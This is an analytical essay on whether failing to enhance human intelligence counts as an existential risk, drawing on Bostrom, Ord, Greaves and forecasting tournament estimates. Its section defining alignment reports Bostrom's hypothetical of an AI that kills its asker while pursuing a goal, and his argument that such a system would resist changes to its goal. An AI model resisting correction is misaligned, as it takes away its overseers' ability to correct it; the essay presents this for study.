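# Is Failing to Enhance Human Intelligence an Existential Risk?

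## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some writers argue that humanity, at its present level of intelligence, will probably destroy itself with technology, above all with engineered pandemics or nuclear weapons. They conclude that failing to become more intelligent is itself an existential risk. Some of them add that artificial intelligence (AI) is the fastest source of new intelligence, and that slowing AI is therefore also an existential risk.

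### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts such catastrophes into several classes, of which sudden extinction is only one. He excluded a conventional world war, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because neither would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He also used "risk" to mean probability given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was in fact impossible, but because nobody could rule it out at the time, Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk.

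*Background risk* is existential risk from all sources other than AI. The usual examples are engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but such dangers can arise without malice. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice as pests and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature.

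A *state risk* accumulates for as long as someone stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, a family living in a house with faulty wiring risks a fire every year. If the yearly chance is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one fire within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so 0.2% a year comes to about 10% over fifty years and 18% over a hundred. A *transition risk* (some authors say "step risk") is one that people face once, when they go through an event such as surgery. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk for humanity, and creating a superintelligence would be a transition risk. Leaving a dangerous state early reduces the total risk, but delaying a transition may be safer if the time is used to prepare, as when a patient postpones an operation until the surgeon has had more practice.

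*Intelligence*, in this debate, means the general ability to solve problems. *IQ* is a score on intelligence tests, scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in a reference population. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130 and one in 740 above 145. An IQ gives a person's place in a population, so someone with a score of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with 100. A population's average can rise only when measured against a fixed, older scale. Average scores rose this way over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Bostrom noted in 2002 that it was still unsettled whether the rise reflected real gains in important intellectual functions.

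*Intelligence enhancement*, also called human intelligence amplification (HIA), is any method that raises the problem-solving ability of living people or people yet to be born.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a wider definition, which left open whether such an intellect would run on a computer or in cultured brain tissue. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing, and the scientific community because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Under the first, narrower definition, a brilliant enhanced human is not a superintelligence. This distinction matters because much of the debate is about whether to enhance people or build machines.

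*Alignment* means making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In Bostrom's example of failure, an AI asked by its makers to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Such a mistake may be impossible to correct afterwards. Bostrom argues that a system with a definite top goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, since the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

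### The argument in numbered form

The argument has four premises and two conclusions.

(1) Background risk is substantial at present levels of intelligence.

(2) Limited intelligence is a main cause of that risk, and remedies that leave intelligence as it is will not suffice.

(3) More intelligence would lower total risk.

(4) Enough of it can arrive in time.

Conclusion A: failing to enhance intelligence is an existential risk.

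Conclusion B: where AI is the quickest source of intelligence, slowing it has an existential cost.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Someone may think nuclear war is a serious danger, as premise 1 requires, but blame it on rivalry between states, which intelligent governments engage in as readily as unintelligent ones. Premise 2 also makes a strong claim about remedies. Even if human error causes most of the danger, a treaty or a stockpile of vaccines might contain it without making anyone more intelligent.

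Premise 3 must cover total risk, including risk from AI, because more intelligent people would be better at building weapons and AI as well as at preventing disasters. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reject it for roughly this reason. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they fear that raising people's cognitive abilities would bring cheaper nuclear bombs and more potent pathogens sooner. Premise 4 concerns timing. If it is false, humanity may still perish for lack of intelligence, but enhancement could not prevent this, and conclusion A gives nobody a reason to act.

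### How the two conclusions come apart

Unlike conclusion A, conclusion B assumes that AI is the quickest source of intelligence and that people could use that intelligence against pandemics and war, which they could not do with a misaligned superintelligence. Even then, B shows only that delaying AI has a downside. Someone can accept that each year without advanced AI prolongs exposure to background risk and still favor delay because it reduces the risk from AI's arrival by more.

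In his 2003 paper Bostrom went beyond B and argued that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He compared developing superintelligence before and after molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom, which in their most dangerous form would copy themselves). He reasoned that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will probably be developed eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks in either case. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help to remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence.

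Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence 20%, and that a successful superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology entirely. Developing superintelligence first then gives a total risk of 20%, and developing nanotechnology first gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. But if people use the extra years to work on alignment and halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%, developing nanotechnology first gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, and waiting is very slightly safer. Bostrom's ordering argument is therefore sound only if delay does little to make superintelligence safer, and this is where the phrases "with great care" and "as soon as possible" are in tension. The argument also depends on nobody being able to postpone superintelligence indefinitely.

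Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts something close to conclusion A but draws the opposite lesson about AI. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and now works on human intelligence amplification. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he holds that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities), everyone will die. If so, slowing AI gives up no protection, because the AI would never have provided any. He wants more intelligent people because nobody knows how to align an AGI, or how to keep nearly everyone convinced for a hundred years not to build one, and he thinks progress on both problems is limited mainly by a lack of ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, likewise propose holding back superintelligence and enhancing people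 first.

Premise 1 is about risk from everything except AI, but Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument is chiefly about AI. He thinks any delay of AGI would be unstable, so a world that has paused AI is vulnerable too, and the chance that somebody breaks the pause accumulates year by year like any other state risk. Someone who thought engineered pandemics and nuclear war quite unlikely to end humanity could reject premise 1 and still want enhancement for this reason.

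### From Vinge to the present

The contrast between amplified humans and AI is older than the argument. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification". He thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

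Vinge's idea of amplification was broad enough to include a scientist with a good workstation. He supposed that such a pair could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. By this definition, premise 4 is trivially true because the enhancement has already happened. But premise 3 is harder to believe, since decades of better computers and networks did not obviously make the world safer.

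Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building a mind from scratch, but he could not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved through a long history of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one. His argument was about the danger of superhuman intelligence itself, not pandemics or war. He thought governments could not prevent superhuman intelligence, because each advance in automation gives a competitive advantage to whoever makes it.

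Bostrom made the link to other dangers in 2002. He thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion, and the figure covers AI as well as background risk. Since bans on profitable technologies seldom hold everywhere, he recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. He named superintelligence, intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance among the technologies that would help against many threats at once. Augmentation could make people smarter individually and collectively, and he saw a strong case, at least at first sight, for pursuing it as vigorously as possible. This is premise 3, and his argument also contains the materials for both conclusions. But recommending enhancement as a way to lower existential risk is a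 weaker claim than conclusion A, that the absence of enhancement is itself an existential risk.

The idea reached a wider public in 2009, when the futurist Jamais Cascio published an article called "Get Smarter" in *The Atlantic*. A blog post titled *Get Smarter Futurism* quotes his list of dangers, which included climate change, the end of fossil fuels, a fragile food supply, pandemics, and new biological and nanoscale technologies. He wrote that these threatened "broad disruption or even devastation", which is much less than extinction. io9's *Google Is Making Us Smarter* reproduces his answer, which was that humanity could survive as it had before, by getting smarter, but this time without waiting for evolution. Like Vinge, he counted tools as well as drugs as ways of getting smarter, but he disagreed with Vinge and Bostrom about AI. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes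 nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, highlighted that he suspected a stand-alone artificial mind would be a tool of narrow use and nothing apocalyptic. It also noted that Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, disagreed. Someone who shares Cascio's view of AI has no reason to accept conclusion B or to fear superintelligence.

Online readers of the article soon argued over premise 3. Some expected a more intelligent public to hold fewer false beliefs and vote for better government. Others replied that fairly intelligent, well-meaning people would be the most likely cause of accidents with biotechnology or AI, so having more of them would lead to more accidents. In the same period, the philosopher Mark Walker argued that creating beings more capable than present humans was civilisation's best chance of avoiding extinction. The idea remained marginal for some time. Pocket's copy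 of the *Slate* essay *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity* describes cognitive and moral enhancement as "quite speculative" ways of reducing existential risk that were only beginning to gain ground.

The revival of 2025 and 2026 came largely from people who had worked on alignment and grown pessimistic about it, and the movement is still small. In March 2026 Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), he complained that searching the forum for human intelligence amplification and its synonyms found only a handful of results. One reader replied with six earlier threads, three with "genetic enhancement" in the title and the others about eugenics, race science and white supremacist ideology, and objected to reopening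 a subject so closely tied to eugenics. Benson-Tilsen answered that he generally avoids the word "enhancement" here because it seems to presume what counts as better, and so brings in a little of the eugenic outlook he rejects.

Another reader disputed premise 4, arguing that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, while AGI might arrive within 15. TsviBT put the wait at 15 to 20 years and conceded most of the point, but added that enhancement would also help by showing that nobody needs to stake everything on AGI. His first priority was still a pause, which he saw as the main hope if AGI was coming soon. He guessed that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by "a percentage point or something", and admitted that some of the assumptions behind that figure were questionable.

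## Whether not doing something can be an existential risk

Conclusion A, that failing to enhance intelligence is an existential risk, can mean three things. On the *stagnation reading*, never enhancing intelligence is itself the catastrophe, because humanity permanently falls short of what it could have become. On the *risk-factor reading*, the lack of enhancement makes catastrophes such as nuclear war more likely. On the *opportunity-cost reading*, humanity only forgoes a benefit, like a worker who turns down a better-paid job.

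If background risk from events such as pandemics and war were zero, the risk-factor reading would be false, but the stagnation reading could still be true. The opportunity-cost reading is the easiest to defend, but a forgone benefit is existential only if the loss is drastic and permanent.

### Bostrom's classes and Ord's risk factors

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, all of which refer to technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible:

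- *Extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it levels off or because it collapses and never recovers.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair, for example by giving way to machines that are not conscious.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

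The stagnation reading belongs in the stagnation class. The risk-factor reading doesn't fit in a single class, because a lack of intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in any of the four. A benefit that humanity forgoes for a time doesn't belong in any of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a slightly different scheme. According to *what is existential security*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Stagnation is not on this list, so a civilisation that levelled off at today's standard would qualify only if it counted as a dystopia, and many of its inhabitants might dispute that description.

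Ord also distinguishes risks from *risk factors*, which raise the probability of existential catastrophe whether or not they could cause one by themselves. War between great powers is the usual example. Past rivalries between such powers sped up the development of rocketry and enlarged weapons stockpiles (poppinfresh, 2022, *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*). Ord suggests looking for risk factors among the things that impair humanity's ability to make good decisions, and limited intelligence is an obvious candidate.

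As a risk factor, non-enhancement contributes the probability of existential catastrophe if humanity does not enhance itself, minus the probability if it does. This comparison should include only the effects of non-enhancement, because non-enhancement can also be evidence of a catastrophe that something else caused. If a historian in the far future learned that humanity never enhanced anyone, this would be bad news, but partly because the most likely explanation might be that a war had destroyed the laboratories. The war would then have caused both the catastrophe and the lack of enhancement.

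In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) handles cases like this by distinguishing two ways of updating a probability. One can condition on an event, treating it as evidence, or ask what the event would cause if it happened, with its past causes unchanged. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and its subjects later find this out. The discovery is evidence of a catastrophe, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over. The risk-factor reading requires the causal comparison, so a correlation between low intelligence and disaster would not be enough to establish it.

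### Three cases

Suppose a civilisation could build a system for deflecting asteroids but doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an impact that would cause extinction during the system's lifetime is one in 10,000, and the system would stop nine in ten such asteroids. Failing to build it then adds nine in 100,000 to the chance of extinction. The civilisation runs this extra risk even if no asteroid arrives. An omission can therefore contribute to existential risk as a risk factor, although the risk itself is the asteroid.

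Enhancement is only partly like the deflection system. A deflection system targets one well-understood danger, although someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Greater intelligence would affect every danger, and premise 3's claim that it would lower the total risk is disputed.

It would be remarkable for a civilisation to survive for a million years at today's level. Ord argues that even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees catastrophe eventually. If the yearly risk is one in 100,000, the probability of catastrophe within a million years is above 99.99%. At one in a million, it is still 63%. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, a civilisation must keep the yearly risk below about one in 10 million. Anyone who expects humanity to stay at today's level should therefore expect extinction rather than a long plateau, unless humanity can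 make itself very safe by other means.

But if the civilisation does last, no other catastrophe has struck, so anything that has gone badly wrong must be the stagnation itself. Two further claims must be true for a lack of enhancement to cause that stagnation. The first is that unenhanced people could never reach technological maturity. This is doubtful, because people with much the same brains went from stone tools to nuclear reactors, and a million years leaves a lot of time for knowledge to accumulate. The second is that machines could not do the thinking instead. In a 2023 interview for the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom told Florence Read that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through machine superintelligence. If he is right, a civilisation with unenhanced people and well-aligned AI need not stagnate, and one that enhanced its people but never built AI might still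 fall well short of a really great future.

The answer also depends on what "potential" means. Greaves prefers to measure it by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A civilisation then loses potential as it becomes less likely to change, even if it still could. She rejects two other definitions. The first equates potential with the value of the best future that remains possible. By that measure the million-year civilisation has lost very little, since it could still decide to enhance itself next year. Greaves rejects this definition because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. The second assumes that humanity will follow the best possible course from now on. That course would presumably include enhancement, so neglecting enhancement could never count as a loss.

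In the last case, a civilisation enhances itself twenty years later than it could have. It loses the benefits for those years, which is an opportunity cost, and remains exposed to whatever dangers enhancement would have reduced. If the yearly existential risk is 0.1% without enhancement and 0.05% with it (again invented numbers), the delay adds about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If the civilisation survives, however, it has not stagnated, and its long-term prospects need not be worse than if it had acted promptly.

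### Delay and renunciation

Bostrom told Read that an existential catastrophe must have "some sort of indefinite longevity". He acknowledged that the collapse of present civilisation might not qualify, because another might rise after hundreds or thousands of years. By that standard, a setback of twenty years is far too short to qualify.

Greaves notes that a temporary disaster could in principle be as bad as extinction. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. A definition based only on expected value therefore does not require permanence, and she suggests adding that condition to keep attention on realistic dangers. Twenty more years of ordinary human life would not be nearly as bad as either the sadist's crime or extinction.

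Permanently renouncing enhancement is different, but one generation's decision against it does not bind later generations. For the loss to be permanent, something must stop them from reversing that decision, such as a ban that nobody can repeal or a collapse that destroys the necessary science. Even then, permanence is a matter of degree. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It would be strange to deny that the regime's arrival was an existential catastrophe, but also strange to call it one if humanity did escape. They conclude that potential is not all-or-nothing, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On this definition, a worldwide ban on enhancement with a 1% chance of repeal could be an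 existential catastrophe if enhancement matters enough, but a twenty-year moratorium that reliably expired would not be.

A long enough delay can become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom worried in the same interview about a "permafrost", in which AI acquires such a stigma that nobody ever develops it, and he thought it unlikely that civilisation would stay on track through a wait of a thousand years. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a thousand-year wait carries a 63% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% for a twenty-year wait. According to the commentary *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, people who worry about existential risk commonly think that never building advanced AI would be tragic. Many of them therefore want a delay but not a permanent ban. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of the present era as a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey, and not as a cliff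 that one can and should pull back from, which would mean that stopping halfway is not safe either.

### What delay costs in "Astronomical Waste"

In another 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. An advanced civilisation could support worthwhile lives with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives.

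His larger estimate allows for simulated minds. He assumed that a civilisation could extract 10^42 computer operations per second from each star and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. Dividing the total for all the stars by the amount needed for one brain gives 10^38 minds running at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second.

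The best case for the stagnation reading rests on these numbers. A steady population of eight billion people who live to eighty produces about 100 million new lives a year, or 10^14 in a million years. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the supercluster could match this in ten seconds. If value adds up across lives as he assumes, the million-year civilisation has lost nearly all the value it could have had, however pleasant it was to live in. Someone who thinks that a million years of good lives is a fine achievement, and that merely possible people have no claim to exist, will not consider this a catastrophe.

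Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the figures also seem to favor the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically affect lasts for years or decades. Suppose that the usable future is a billion years long and equally valuable throughout. A delay of 10 million years would then lose one percent of its value, the same expected loss as from one percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom's own figure for this delay is "over 10 million years". On these assumptions, a twenty-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers existential risk by more than about two millionths of a percentage point.

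Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise the total number of worthwhile lives should, as a practical rule, minimise existential risk. This holds not only for strict utilitarians but on any view that adds up value across people without discounting the future, and he thought it would still hold with some discounting or some decline in the value of extra lives. It can fail on a person-affecting view, because people alive today cannot wait 10 million years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up that view and favours much less delay.

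This means that almost all the harm from a delay comes from the risk that builds up in the meantime, not from the lost time itself. On Bostrom's figures, the percentage point that Benson-Tilsen hoped to gain from getting strong enhancement ten years sooner is worth about a million times as much as the ten years themselves. The same holds for conclusion B. From this long-term viewpoint, the later arrival of AI's benefits is hardly a reason not to slow AI. Delay is a serious objection only if slowing AI raises total existential risk, which is possible because, as Bostrom points out in his 2026 paper, forgoing superintelligence does not provide "a risk-free baseline".

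### Whether every untried improvement would count

If not doing something can be an existential risk, the term may become so broad that it means little more than "missed opportunity". A better voting system, a cure for depression or a reform of the universities might each improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the logic of conclusion A, neglecting any of them would be an existential risk.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recognize that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve something extremely good is an existential catastrophe, because the definition compares humanity with the best it could become. They prefer to describe such cases as the absence of an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe. If life fails to arise on a planet where it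 might have, they find it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe did not occur than that a catastrophe lasts for billions of years.

Greaves lists human enhancement among possible future eucatastrophes. She also shows that whether its absence is a catastrophe depends on how likely enhancement was to begin with. As an invented example, suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity enhances itself, 20 if it never does, and 0 if it goes extinct now.

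| Prior chance of enhancement | Expected value of the future | Change if humanity never enhances | Change if humanity enhances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | −17% | +317% |
| 50% | 60 | −67% | +67% |
| 95% | 96 | −79% | +4% |

Greaves would accept either 50% or 90% as the "large fraction" whose loss makes a catastrophe. At a threshold of 50%, never enhancing is a catastrophe if enhancement was as likely as not, or nearly certain. It is not one if enhancement was unlikely, because everyone already expected to go without it. At a threshold of 90%, never enhancing is not a catastrophe in any of these rows, and would be one only if an unenhanced future were worth less than a tenth of the expected value. Some advocates complain that almost nobody is working on enhancement, but the more neglected it is, the less natural it is to call continued neglect a catastrophe, and the better "existential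 hope" describes what they offer.

She adds that one may reserve the word "catastrophe" for events in the ordinary sense. If humanity never founds a self-sufficient settlement on another planet, that is not an event, though founding one would be. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe, and by the same reasoning so could an irreversible ban on enhancement.

In the asteroid case, an omission still plainly raised the risk of extinction. Defenders of conclusion A can answer the objection by stating a baseline (what would happen otherwise, and over what period) and how much enhancement would lower the chance of existential catastrophe relative to it. Unlike "Humanity is too stupid to survive", the claim "Strong enhancement by 2065 instead of 2075 would lower existential risk by one percentage point" gives both a baseline and a change in probability, so people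 can argue about the number. Most untried improvements fail this test because nobody can show that they would change the probability appreciably.

A baseline also prevents double counting. Suppose that existential risk over some period is 10%, and that a vaccine stockpile, an arms treaty or an enhancement programme would each cut it to 2% alone. Neglecting each one then seems to add eight percentage points of risk, or 24 points in all, although the total risk is only ten points. If the stockpile and the treaty are already in place, enhancement can remove at most the remaining two points. Premise 2, that other remedies will not suffice, is therefore partly a claim about the baseline.

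Some critics would prefer to drop the vocabulary of existential risk. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that rules of thumb have come to be treated as definitions and distract people from comparing expected values. Conclusion A is open to this complaint on the stagnation reading, which can make a disputed judgement about how good the future ought to be sound like a warning of extinction. The risk-factor reading is less open to it, because the change in probability it claims is an input to an expected-value comparison.

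## How much risk humanity runs without greater intelligence

The size of the background risk limits how much risk enhancement can remove. If pandemics, war and new technologies together had a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century, eliminating that risk would improve humanity's chances by only a tenth of a percentage point. Assessing Premise 1 therefore requires a numerical estimate of the background risk, and published estimates differ by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

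Some of the disagreement comes from the word "catastrophe". A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, roughly ten times as many as the Second World War, and leave more than seven billion. A worse disaster might destroy states and industry, but the survivors might rebuild over several centuries. Only extinction or a permanent collapse is existential. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, begins with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. The first would leave about 80 million survivors. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

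### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He based the figures on personal judgement after surveying the dangers, not on a model. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warned readers that he meant the numbers only to show the right order of magnitude. The post adds that readers could still anchor their own estimates to them.

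Comparing these figures with the waiting times for enhancement or AI requires a yearly rate. For a state risk with yearly probability *p*, the risk over a century is *R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, so *p* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/100).

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
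| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |

The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one. For engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks, this is 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50, or about 91.6%. The combined risk is about 8.4% a century, or 0.088% a year. At that rate, a twenty-year wait carries a risk of about 1.7% and a forty-year wait about 3.5%.

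Adding nuclear war and natural pandemics raises the total for the century only from 8.4% to 8.5%. Someone who accepts Ord's figures and worries mainly about nuclear war therefore has little support for premise 1. Engineered pandemics account for 3.3 percentage points, and more than half of the total comes from the two categories for unspecified dangers.

Ord's figure for nuclear war is low because he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. War could still raise existential risk indirectly, for example by leading states to develop engineered pathogens.

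In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed his estimates but didn't issue new ones. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much. He judged that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also stopped funding it. These changes make a war more likely, but they affect the risk of extinction mainly if the arsenals grow large enough to create the missing pathway from war to extinction.

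Ord saw some changes that lower the risk from pandemics and others that raise it. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected to wait at least a couple of years. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light could stop airborne diseases from spreading indoors. But scientists were still making pathogens more transmissible or more deadly to study them, and biotechnology was becoming available to people with less skill, a trend that AI accelerates. Few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but he pointed out that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include one who does.

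### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurately predicting near-term events. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked through four stages, revised their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for good written arguments. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

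The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

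Nuclear war is the most likely catastrophe in this table, but the superforecasters thought it about 54 times less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* explains that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the explosions and probably the nuclear winter that followed, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities. The gap between the two columns is much smaller for AI, perhaps because AI could hunt down survivors.

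The superforecasters' figures for extinction from nuclear war and pathogens add up to less than 0.09%, about a hundredth of Ord's 8.4%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Ord, because his figures also cover unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, run about twenty years longer, and allow for unforeseen technologies. The superforecasters may have allowed for unforeseen technologies too, since their separate forecast for extinction from all causes was 1%, about twice the sum of their forecasts for individual causes. Medians need not add up, but if we subtract their AI forecast from that 1% and attribute the rest to other causes, their background risk is about 0.6%.

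Neither figure supports the strong claim that humanity will *probably* destroy itself soon by means other than AI. At a constant 0.088% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after nearly 800 years, and at the constant rate implied by 0.6% by 2100, it takes about 9,000 years. Someone who believes the strong claim must expect the yearly risk to rise sharply or think that both estimates are far too low.

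The tournament's experts were more worried. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. AI might account for half of that 6%, since the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI.

In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that biorisk experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about natural pathogens, for which the experts gave a 0.85% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction. For engineered pathogens, the experts gave 3% and 1%, which is about four times the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe and a hundred times their estimate for extinction. Much of the disagreement is about whether a terrible engineered pandemic would kill nearly everyone.

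The reasons for this disagreement are hard to determine. The organisers feared that discussing extinction by pathogen would generate dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written arguments. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts because they studied existential risk. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' estimate rose slightly.

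The experts' forecasts about particular routes to disaster were also surprisingly mild. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with these forecasts, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050. If they were thinking of AI, some of their 1% is not background risk.

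### Technologies nobody has foreseen

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to take unforeseen dangers seriously, even though assigning them a probability may seem arbitrary when there is no mechanism to examine. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck and not to careful policy.

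His main example is a world with "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The discoverer might try to keep this secret, but could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but people would wonder why the departments had closed. Eventually an extortionist, a nihilist or someone who was just curious would find out. Nobody in 1933 could have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

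The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent serious crimes, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

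Technology can raise the risk that someone destroys civilisation, even if human nature stays the same, by putting the means within reach of more people. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one person in 100 million would use a civilisation-destroying weapon if able to make one. If a thousand people can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.001%. If a million can, the chance is 1%, and if 100 million can, it is 63%.

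Even if the hypothesis is true, premise 1 does not follow. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves world economic output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but uses the weaker one because he wants to know when drastic policies would be justified, and a disaster short of extinction is enough to justify them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The remedies he considers, preventive policing and global governance, do not depend on making anyone more intelligent.

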